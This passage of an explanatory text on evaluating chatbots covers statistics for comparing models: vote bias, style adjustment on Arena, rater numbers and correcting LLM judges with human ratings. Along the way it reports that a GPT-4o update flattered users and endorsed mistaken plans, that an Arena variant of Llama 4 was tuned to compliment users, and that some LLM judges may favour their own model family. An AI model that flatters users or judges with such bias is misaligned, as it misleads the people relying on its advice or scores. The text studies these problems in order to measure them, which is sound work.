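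OpenAI had not agreed on how much weight to give the testers' impressions in the decision. "Slightly off" does not describe what was wrong or how serious it was, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over problems with personality or other behavior, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for interested users.

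This case does not show that testers' impressions should always take priority. Neither account reports how many testers had doubts, or how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If testers feel uneasy about half of all updates, their unease is weak evidence of a problem with any one of them. A company could record testers' predictions before each release and compare them with what happens afterwards.

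### What a small blind panel could have shown

A panel with a rubric might have turned the testers' unease into a specific finding, though this is conjecture, since OpenAI describes no such test. For example, five people could compare the old and new versions' replies to the same 40 prompts, without knowing which version wrote which. In each prompt, the user would have a bad plan or a mistaken belief. Using the rubric, the panel would pick the reply that does more to endorse that plan or belief without good reason.

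If a majority of the panel would pick the new version as more sycophantic on 75% of such prompts, there is about a 90% chance that the majority would pick it on at least 27 of 40 sampled prompts. If the versions were equally sycophantic, a split of 27 to 13 or wider, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time. The panel could therefore have detected a large change, but nobody knows whether the real change was that large.

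Such a panel could also have missed the problem. Most of the sycophancy failures that Pulipaka and colleagues found came after the first reply, so single replies might have looked harmless. The raters might also have enjoyed the flattery, which is why the rubric should measure unwarranted endorsement instead of overall quality. And without a rule for how much sycophancy should stop a release, OpenAI might still have favored the users' ratings over the panel's.

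### Why more votes do not remove a shared bias

Votes can measure precisely which answer people like in the moment and still be an invalid measure of tact or helpfulness. Suppose a new version would win 45% of votes against the old one if people judged only helpfulness. If flattery adds 0.4 to the log-odds of a vote for the new version, its share rises to 55%.

| Number of votes | 95% interval for the new version's share |
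|---|---|
| 100 | 45% to 65% |
| 10,000 | 54% to 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 54.9% to 55.1% |

An evaluator can't tell from 100 votes which version users prefer. With 10,000, the less helpful version clearly wins, because extra votes reduce random error but not the effect of flattery. Similarly, if all LLM judges on a panel give higher scores to answers with lists, adding more judges like them doesn't remove that bias.

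The leaderboard Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, has collected more than 82 million votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes filters that remove conversations in which users try to identify the model, as well as votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. These filters can't remove a preference that most ordinary voters share. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena also began ranking models in July 2026 with reward models built from its users' votes. A reward model that predicts votes well will probably reproduce the voters' biases.

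### Ratings that follow expectations

Ratings also depend on what people expect. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (July 2026), 162 people each used one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, each person saw a page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. A third of them read about the model they would use, another third about a stronger model (the "oversold" group), and the rest about a weaker one (the "undersold" group).

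Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and the undersold group at 4.79. The gap narrowed during the tasks but did not close, even though the oversold group had weaker models on average. One passage in the paper places the first survey before the description page. If that were the order, the page could not have caused the initial gap. The passage is probably a mistake, because the rest of the paper puts the page first and chance would rarely produce such a large gap (p = 0.0009).

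The study then looked for what predicted the change in each person's ratings. The figures are correlations.

| Possible predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in the person's confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The quality of the work had no significant relationship with the change in ratings. Noise in the quality scores may partly explain this, because GPT-5 scored the work and its scores agreed only weakly with those of human raters on the message and the acronyms. But the scores were not all noise, since they rose with the real strength of the model (standardized effect 0.44). The description had no significant effect on quality. The other two correlations may be somewhat inflated, because each person gave both answers in the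 same session and a good mood could raise both.

GPT-5 may also have favored work done with GPT models. In a sample that people also scored, GPT-5's scores were higher than theirs by 0.33 points for work done with GPT models and 0.15 points for work done with Claude models, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). GPT-5's ranking also agreed less with people's for GPT models (0.18) than for Claude models (0.48), but with about 27 submissions per model family, that could easily be chance.

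The paper extends its conclusion to the preference data behind public leaderboards, where the effect is probably weaker. Arena hides the models' names until people have voted, so a model's reputation can affect a vote only if the voter recognizes the model's style. Expectations are also unlikely to explain GPT-4o's good trial results if both groups thought they were using the ordinary ChatGPT. Expectations matter more when a company compares named products, or ratings from before and after a publicized launch.

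### Which traits win votes

A vote doesn't record why a reply won. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, look for the reasons afterwards. Their software takes pairs of replies that people have already compared and has an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, choose which reply shows more of each of 40 traits, such as politeness or confidence. The judge can also answer that a trait doesn't apply. The software then compares these choices with the human votes:

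strength = relevance × kappa

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge could pick one reply as showing more of the trait. The software calculates kappa with chance agreement set at 50%. In 10,000 Arena conversations from 2024, structured formatting had a relevance of 0.71 and a kappa of 0.24, which multiply to a strength of 0.17. That kappa means people chose the more structured reply in about 62% of the relevant pairs.

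Formatting had the highest strength in the Arena data, followed by verbosity (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11). Conciseness (−0.09) and admitting limitations or uncertainty (−0.05) tended to lose votes.

Traits closer to sycophancy had low strength because two replies rarely differed in them. Agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong had a strength of 0.02 and a relevance of 0.05. Its kappa was 0.29, so when replies did differ on this trait, the more agreeable one won about 65% of the time. In MultiPref, a dataset with more controlled ratings, the same trait had a kappa of −0.36 and won only about 32% of the time. A developer who looks only at strength could overlook a trait that is rare in the data but becomes common once training rewards it.

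These figures for agreement are tentative. One of the researchers checked the LLM judge by labeling 100 pairs for ten traits, but agreeing with the user was not one of those traits. A judge may also have trouble telling whether the user was wrong.

In MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo voted on each pair of responses. The table gives the strength of five traits for each set of votes.

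| Trait | Experts | Other people | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

All three groups favored the same traits, but the experts favored them least strongly and GPT-4 Turbo most strongly. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and language models may follow simpler rules of thumb. Alternatively, the experts' votes may have been noisier, which would bring all their figures closer to zero. Having experts vote twice on some pairs would help distinguish between these explanations.

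Developers can also tune a model to the traits that win votes. In April 2025, Arena users voted on an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the public one. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' replies to the same prompts. The Arena version was more verbose (0.97), more enthusiastic (0.95) and more complimentary to the user (0.92), where 1 means it showed more of the trait in every pair.

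### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

Arena tries to separate style from substance by adding style features to the Bradley-Terry model, as in the length correction for LLM judges. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang include four features: length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. They divide the difference in length between two answers by the sum of their lengths, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (pieces of words) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

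According to *RSI Arena* (2026), Arena's leaderboard has shown adjusted scores by default since May 2025. The adjustment can change rankings substantially. On Compar:IA, a similar leaderboard run by the French government, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th in July 2026.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, used 137,293 French votes to test whether such adjustments make a ranking more accurate. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But adjusting for formatting alone slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven capability benchmarks. None of these drops was statistically clear, so the data don't show which ranking is better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

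Capability benchmarks would not show whether ratings of tact or humor should be adjusted for style, because style can be part of these traits. In a separate analysis, Arena also adjusted for emojis and for tone, which an LLM judge had sorted into five levels from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. If two models differed only in that one was always very positive and the other always neutral, the adjustment would score them equally. This is correct if the warmth is empty charm, but if it comforts people who need comfort, the adjustment removes credit for real tact.

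The adjustment also applies the same correction to every prompt. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena says is probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. The adjustment treats a funny roast the user wanted the same way as unprovoked rudeness. Arena has recognized a related problem with web searches, where style affected votes differently, so in August 2025 it made unadjusted scores the default on its search leaderboard.

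Adjusting for length and formatting also doesn't correct for flattery in a short, plain reply. Adding a flattery score to the statistical model would help only if the score distinguished undeserved praise from deserved. An audit like the one for LLM judges, in which people rate both the original reply and a rewritten one, could show how much of a feature's effect is legitimate. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang call their analysis observational and want to run randomized trials.

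### The case for user ratings

Users still have information that no outside panel has. They ask about their own problems in their own words, and they know how a reply made them feel. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, experts' ratings poorly predicted how supported the recipients felt. A company that ignored its users could build a chatbot they don't want to talk to, even if experts rate it highly.

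Votes also reflect qualities other than charm. Factual correctness was among the traits that won most often on Arena, and Compar:IA's unadjusted ranking correlated at 0.72 with a broad index of capabilities across 38 models. User feedback also helped alert OpenAI to the problem with GPT-4o within two days of the full release. The earlier trial had averaged users' reactions, and OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests lacked the signals needed to show sycophancy in enough detail.

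A company could preserve some of that detail by replacing the thumbs-up with more specific questions for a sample of users, such as whether a reply was kind, whether it was honest and whether it told them anything they didn't want to hear. Waiting before asking would help with some traits. The woman who missed the promotion can say at once whether the chatbot's reply was kind, but she can judge whether it was right about her presentation only after she has talked to her manager. Even long-term satisfaction can be misleading, though, since people may spend years enjoying a chatbot that never contradicts them.

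## How many prompts, replies and raters a comparison of two models needs

The imagined panel for the GPT-4o update needed only 40 prompts because it was looking for a large change, but developers often care about smaller ones. Suppose a company wants to know whether model A is more tactful than model B, and can pay for 300 ratings of each model's replies on a scale from 1 to 7. It could have ten people rate each of 30 replies, or one person rate each of 300. It could hire three raters or 300. These plans cost roughly the same, but their errors differ widely.

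### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out *generalizability theory* in a 1972 book. Researchers can use it to calculate the error of a comparison for a given number of prompts, replies and raters. Classical test theory has a single error term, while generalizability theory splits error by source, such as raters, test items or occasions (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025). The intraclass correlation does this for a simple table of items and raters, but a comparison of two models has more sources of error.

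| Source of variance | Example | Effect on the difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Some questions draw tactful replies from any model | Cancels if both models answer the same prompts |
| Rater (leniency) | Ben gives everything low scores | Cancels if each rater scores both models equally often |
| Model-by-prompt | A is better with grief, B with office disputes | Shrinks with more prompts |
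| Reply | A's second answer to a prompt is ruder than its first | Shrinks with more replies |
| Rater-by-model | Ben dislikes A's indirect style | Shrinks only with more raters |
| Noise | Ben is in a bad mood for one rating | Shrinks with more ratings |

Noise here also includes a rater's taste for one particular reply.

Let P be the number of prompts, S the number of replies each model gives to a prompt, K the number of ratings per reply, and R the number of different raters, each of whom scores both models. The variance of the difference between the two models' average scores is then

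(2/P) × (model-by-prompt + reply/S + noise/(S × K)) + 2 × (rater-by-model)/R

The factor of 2 appears because both models' averages contain error. The square root of the expression is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured difference and the difference a study of unlimited size would find. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured difference.

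The examples below assume variances of 0.20 for model-by-prompt, 0.30 for reply, 1.00 for noise and 0.10 for rater-by-model. These values are invented but plausible for a 7-point scale. A rater-by-model variance of 0.10 means that a typical rater's opinion of a model differs from the average rater's by about a third of a point, after adjusting for how lenient the rater is.

### More prompts or more ratings per reply

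Leaving out the rater term for now, the table shows four ways to spend 300 ratings per model.

| Prompts | Replies per prompt | Ratings per reply | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Ten ratings of a reply give a good estimate of that reply's tact, but the company wants to measure the model's tact, and 30 replies are a small sample of its behavior. With 30 prompts and one reply to each, even unlimited ratings would leave a standard error of 0.18. A single rating of a reply is noisy, but over 300 replies the noise averages out, along with the differences between prompts and replies. By the formula, the standard error for any fixed number of ratings is smallest when each rating uses a new prompt, whatever the variances are.

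Studies of real evaluations mostly favor adding new items over repeating measurements of the same ones. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were consistently more stable when raters scored each document once than when they scored half as many documents twice. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested a similar choice on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on new questions and then on new wordings.

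Good prompts can be expensive, while extra replies from a model cost almost nothing. If writing a prompt costs as much as nine ratings, the best plan under the assumed variances is to have each model reply to every prompt five or six times and to rate each reply once. Rating a second reply is more useful than rating the first reply again, because it also averages out the variation between replies.

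Setting the model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its replies, to zero would remove the reply term, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this. The model would no longer behave as it does for users, and the variance between questions may increase. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Zero temperature rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions, and sampling more replies to each question can't reduce this variance.

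### Shared prompts and clusters of prompts

The formula assumes that both models answer the same prompts. If each model got its own 300 prompts and the prompts themselves had a variance of 0.40, the variance of the difference would rise by 27%. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) analyzed six sets of human-rated machine translations and found that using separate inputs for each system increased the variance by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference on each question and basing the standard error on those differences.

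The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. A company might write 30 situations and produce ten versions of each, such as a missed promotion for a nurse, a teacher and a salesperson. If model A handles one version badly, it probably handles the others badly too. The ten versions form a *cluster*, and treating them as ten independent prompts makes the standard error too small.

Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. MGSM contains 250 mathematics questions translated into several languages, for 2,500 questions in all. Its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points when Miller treated translations of the same question as related, so the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. The standard error tripled on DROP, which has many questions about each passage, but rose by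 only about a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the effect varies this much, evaluators need to calculate it for their own prompts.

To compare two models, the calculation starts with the A-minus-B difference on each prompt. Software for clustered standard errors then accounts for the correlation among those differences within each situation. If the company has only 30 situations, it should report that number beside the 300 prompts.

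### Why the number of raters matters

The rater term does not contain P, so adding prompts cannot reduce it. The next table assumes 300 prompts, one reply from each model and one rating per reply. The last column shows the smallest difference the study has an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 standard errors. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps false positives at 5%, and 0.84, which gives the 80% chance of detection.

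| Raters | Prompts per rater | Standard error | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 people | 1 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 60 people | 5 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 10 people | 30 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 3 people | 100 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| 1 LLM judge | 300 | 0.46 | 1.28 |
| 1 LLM judge | Unlimited | 0.45 | 1.25 |

Every row with 300 prompts has the same number of ratings. Three raters who happen to like A's style could give it a lead that most people would not. The detectable difference with three raters is actually larger than 0.78, because three people give a poor estimate of how much raters differ.

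The rows for the LLM judge assume that its preferences between models differ from other judges' as much as one person's do from other people's. Under this assumption, its standard error can never fall below 0.45. With 10,000 prompts, a calculation that leaves out the rater term would give a standard error of 0.02, and the resulting 95% interval would contain the true difference only about 6% of the time.

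The company could avoid the rater term by asking only which model this judge prefers. Koo and Li's guideline allows evaluators to treat raters as fixed in this way. But to claim that A is more tactful to users, the company needs raters who represent those users.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested what happens when an analysis ignores that the same people rate many items. They repeatedly drew random samples from three datasets of ratings of safety, toxicity and offensiveness. In one, people had rated social media comments in batches of 20. For that dataset, detecting a simulated difference in accuracy between two models took 500 ratings when the sampling treated each comment's ratings as unrelated to the others, and 2,500 when it kept the batches and their raters together.

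The fivefold increase is approximate because Pandita and colleagues tried only certain budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The real increase could be from about twofold to tenfold. Their models labeled the comments instead of writing them, so the result applies most directly to choosing between two LLM judges.

Messing estimated how much three LLM judges varied in deciding whether 141 replies to hazardous prompts were safe, using several wordings of the instructions. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score. Disagreements over particular replies accounted for another 16.7%, and the main effect of wording for less than 0.5%. Three judges are too few to estimate these shares precisely, but judge-related terms made up 68% to 83% of the variance when Messing left out one judge at a time.

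The 43.8% figure overstates the problem for a comparison of two models, because differences in strictness cancel when the same judges score both. Differences in how much judges favor particular models still affect the comparison, but Messing's analysis does not estimate them. They probably exist, given the evidence that some judges favor their own model family.

Messing also used 4,676 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena to test how often one judge's intervals contain the average result from three LLM judges and five wordings. A 95% interval from one judge and one wording contained that average reasonably often with samples of 100 pairs, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because more data made the interval narrower without moving it closer to the average. Intervals that allowed for different judges and wordings contained it at least 95% of the time. Since the average came from LLM judges,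 the experiment doesn't show how close any of the intervals came to human opinion.

Adding a few judges can be worth the cost. On the safety data, Messing projected that three judges with three wordings each would cost nine times as much as one judge with one wording and reduce the standard error by 49%. Three judges with five wordings and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as one judge with one wording, but reduce the error by only another 5%.

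### When each reply needs many ratings

One rating per reply is a poor way to find the best reply. Suppose the company wants to pick the most tactful of A's answers to one prompt as an example for training. The assumed variance is 0.30 for real differences between the answers and 1.00 for the noise in a single rating, so one rating has a reliability of only 0.23. By the Spearman-Brown formula, each answer needs 14 ratings to reach a reliability of 0.80. The 300 ratings would then cover only 21 answers.

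Many ratings per item also help when the evaluator wants to know how opinions vary. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used five datasets with several ratings per item to simulate comparisons between a model that labeled items as people did and one that made extra errors. The researchers looked for the smallest total number of ratings that revealed the difference, and the best way to divide those ratings between items and raters.

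The best number of ratings per item depended on the measure used to compare the models' labels with people's. When the measure was how often a model matched the most common human label, one rating per item was usually best or close to it. When it compared the whole distribution of labels, many more ratings per item were better. For chatbot conversations rated for safety, the first measure needed 1,000 ratings, one per conversation, while the second needed only 500 ratings, but with 80 people rating each conversation.

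Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude from this work that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten. The advice to collect one rating per reply is for comparing the models' averages, which hide splits in opinion, as they did with the pun and the dark joke. If the company wants to know which model divides its users more, it needs at least two ratings of each reply. To estimate what share of users would find one reply rude, it needs many more. With ten raters, that estimate is uncertain by almost 30 percentage points either way.

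*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that the best balance between items and raters depends on the measure. In its simulations, one measure of the distance between models' and people's ratings required at least 25 raters per item even with 1,000 items, while a count of the items on which each model was closer benefited more from extra items than from extra raters. Evaluators therefore have to choose the measure before the number of raters.

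### Correcting an LLM judge with human ratings

An LLM judge can score thousands of replies cheaply, and people can rate some of them to show how far off it is. *Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method from 2023, combines the two:

corrected average = judge's average on all replies + average of (human score − judge's score) on the rated subset

Suppose the judge gives A's 2,000 replies an average of 5.6. People rate a random 200 of these replies, and their scores average 0.6 points lower than the judge's. The corrected average is 5.6 − 0.6 = 5.0.

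The result is right on average even if the judge is badly biased, because the rated subset measures the bias. But the subset has to be a random sample. If people rated only the replies that were hardest for the judge to score, the gap of 0.6 might not apply to the rest. Leaderboards have a similar problem when they use earlier votes to decide which models to compare next. Most work on this method assumes that earlier votes do not affect that choice, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which develops a version for rankings where they do.

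How much the judge helps depends on how closely its scores follow people's from one reply to the next. If the two sets of scores are only weakly related, the gap varies a lot between replies, and 200 of them give a poor estimate of its average. An improved version called PPI++ therefore gives a weak judge less weight:

corrected average = human average on the subset + λ × (judge's average on all replies − judge's average on the subset)

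In the example, people might give the 200 replies an average of 5.1 and the judge might give them 5.7. With λ = 1, the result is 5.1 + (5.6 − 5.7) = 5.0, as before. With λ = 0.5, it is 5.05. With λ = 0, the judge has no influence and the result is 5.1. When the judge's scores are as spread out as people's, the best λ equals the correlation between the two sets of scores.

The table shows how many human ratings the combined data are worth when people have rated 200 of 2,000 replies.

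| Correlation between judge and people | Simple correction (λ = 1) | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 130 | 207 |
| 0.4 | 169 | 234 |
| 0.6 | 244 | 296 |
| 0.8 | 435 | 472 |

If the judge's correlation with human ratings is below 0.5, the simple correction is less precise than averaging the 200 human ratings alone. Using the best λ avoids this, but the gain from a weak judge is tiny. With a correlation of 0.14, which is what the judges in Contreras's study reached on the deference of single replies, a judge would improve precision about as much as four extra human ratings.

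In a comparison of two models, the judge's scores have to track the difference between the models' replies to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues show that the share of human ratings a judge saves is roughly the square of the correlation between the judge's score differences and people's. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the ratings, and one of 0.3 saves about 9%. A negative correlation can also help, because λ can be negative.

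Noise in the human ratings limits that correlation. Under the variances assumed for tact, only a third of the variance in the differences between single ratings is real, so even a judge that matched the human consensus perfectly would correlate with those differences at no more than 0.58 and save at most a third of the ratings. The saving is limited even for such a good judge because the company can confirm that the judge is unbiased only by comparing it with noisy ratings.

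*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences in comparisons of chatbots. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, the correlation between its choices and the human votes would be about 0.37. Using its predictions would then reduce the number of human votes needed by only 13%.

Gao and colleagues tested the correction by drawing 20 to 200 human-rated translations at a time, along with 800 that only an automatic metric had scored. A 95% interval based only on GEMBA, a metric that uses a language model, contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time. After correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone. But in simulations with small samples and occasional extreme scores, the standard significance test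 for the corrected difference gave too many false positives. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test as a more reliable alternative. It assumes the score differences are symmetric around their average.

Their analysis doesn't include disagreement between human raters, and the correction cannot remove it. Suppose people rate both models' replies to 200 prompts, and a judge that perfectly matches the human consensus scores the replies to 2,000 prompts. The judge reduces the standard error from 0.135 to 0.118 with 60 human raters, but only from 0.286 to 0.278 with three, because most of the error then comes from those three people's taste in models. A company that buys a small human-rated sample should therefore spread it over many people.

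### Each model needs its own correction

A judge's bias can differ between two models, so a correction measured on one may be wrong for the other. In the example, the judge's average for A is 5.6 and its gap is −0.6, so A's corrected score is 5.0. Suppose B's average is 5.4, but the judge overrates B's plainer replies by only 0.2. B's corrected score is then 5.2, which is higher than A's. Applying A's correction to both models would wrongly leave A ahead by 0.2.

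| | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average | 5.6 | 5.4 | A by 0.2 |
| Both corrected with A's gap | 5.0 | 4.8 | A by 0.2 |
| Each corrected with its own gap | 5.0 | 5.2 | B by 0.2 |

Subtracting the same number from both averages doesn't change the difference between them, so the shared correction leaves the bias in place. For yes-or-no verdicts, the shared correction can make the comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality as the share of good answers it accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. This number is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend divides by this number, so a low value magnifies any error.

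Fiedler compared answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions with known answers. On biology questions, the quality of the judge, Mistral Large, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In one of the two subjects tested, a correction shared by both models produced a clearly negative difference when the true difference was positive. In some of Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction was also less accurate than the judge's raw scores. He advises evaluators to check and report the judge's quality for each model, and to be cautious with every estimate when that quality is low.

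The choice of correction also matters for a single model. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of tactful replies and 30% of tactless ones, and two-thirds of a model's replies are tactful. People label 200 random replies, and the judge labels an unlimited number.

| Method | 95% interval around the share of tactful replies |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | ± 6.5 points |
| Correction from the judge's two acceptance rates | ± 8.3 points |
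| PPI++ | ± 5.1 points |

The correction based on acceptance rates is less precise here than an estimate that leaves out the judge. Lee and colleagues prefer it because it stays unbiased when the new replies contain a different share of good ones than the labeled sample, as long as the judge's acceptance rates for good and for bad replies stay the same. They also reduce its error by using a small pilot to decide whether people should next label mainly good or mainly bad replies. A company that can draw a fresh random sample from each model doesn't need this protection, and PPI++ is the better choice.

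### The pilot

The company should first choose the smallest difference that would affect its decision, say 0.3 points. It should then replace the assumed variances with realistic estimates. In generalizability theory, estimating the variances is called a generalizability study, and using them to calculate the best design is called a decision study.

A small pilot could have ten people rate both models' replies to the same ten prompts, for 200 ratings. Because everyone rates the same replies, the company can separate disagreement between raters from differences between replies. With one reply per prompt from each model, it cannot separate the model-by-prompt variance from the reply variance, but it needs only their sum if the main study will also use one reply per prompt. Software for mixed models can estimate the variances. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*,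 a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use mixed models to split the variance in benchmark results and estimate each item's difficulty.

The pilot's estimates will be rough. If the true rater-by-model variance is 0.10, ten raters could easily produce an estimate of zero, and the 95% interval would typically reach almost 0.6. An estimate of zero therefore doesn't justify hiring only three raters. It's sensible to use more raters than the pilot suggests, because spreading the same ratings over more people costs little beyond recruiting and instructing them. The pilot can also reveal a ceiling effect or an unclear rubric before the company pays for the full study.

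If the pilot confirms the assumed variances, 72 raters would be enough if each scores both models' replies to five prompts that no other rater sees. That makes 360 prompts and 720 ratings, with a standard error of 0.105 and a smallest detectable difference of just under 0.3. With 17 or fewer raters, no number of prompts would be enough to detect a difference that small. The raters should not know which model wrote a reply, and the order of the two replies should be random.

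### A stopping rule

The simplest rule is to collect all 720 ratings and analyze them once. If the company instead checks the results after each fifth of the data and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of declaring a winner between two equally tactful models. It can check the results once, halfway through, if it requires a p-value below 0.029 both at that check and at the end. The full study then has to be about a tenth larger to keep the same chance of detecting a difference.

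The company should also decide beforehand how it will interpret the final interval, which will extend about 0.21 points either way.

| Measured lead for A | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.15 to 0.57 | A is more tactful |
| 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| 0.15 | −0.06 to 0.36 | Undecided |

An interval that includes zero does not by itself show that the models are equal. In the last row, A could be better by more than the 0.3 points the company cares about. The company can run a new study or accept that it doesn't know, but it shouldn't keep adding raters until the result becomes significant.

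### What to publish

Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and clusters, the difference between the two models with its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between their scores. A study with human raters should also report the number of raters and how they were recruited. In the example, the main result could be reported as "A scored 0.36 points higher than B (95% interval 0.15 to 0.57; 360 prompts, 72 raters, one rating per reply)."

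Readers also need to know which sources of error the interval includes. Messing reanalyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for AI agents. Its published intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard. After Messing allowed for different tasks and different software around the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The published intervals made the ranking look more certain than it was, although overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal.

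If an LLM judge contributed to the scores, the report should include the judge's exact version, instructions and uncorrected average scores. For each model, the report should also give the average gap between human and judge scores, the correlation between them, and the number of human ratings used to calculate both. Readers can then see whether the correction changed which model won.

The company should also disclose how many versions of a model it tested. Messing cites evidence that Meta tried 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best score. If a company tested 27 equally tactful versions with the design above, the top score would typically be about 0.15 points too high by luck. Retesting the chosen version with new prompts and raters would remove this advantage.

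Finally, the company should release the individual ratings with an anonymous code for each rater, so that other evaluators can estimate how much raters disagree about a model and plan their own studies without repeating the pilot. Pandita and colleagues could use only a few datasets because most public ones leave out such codes.
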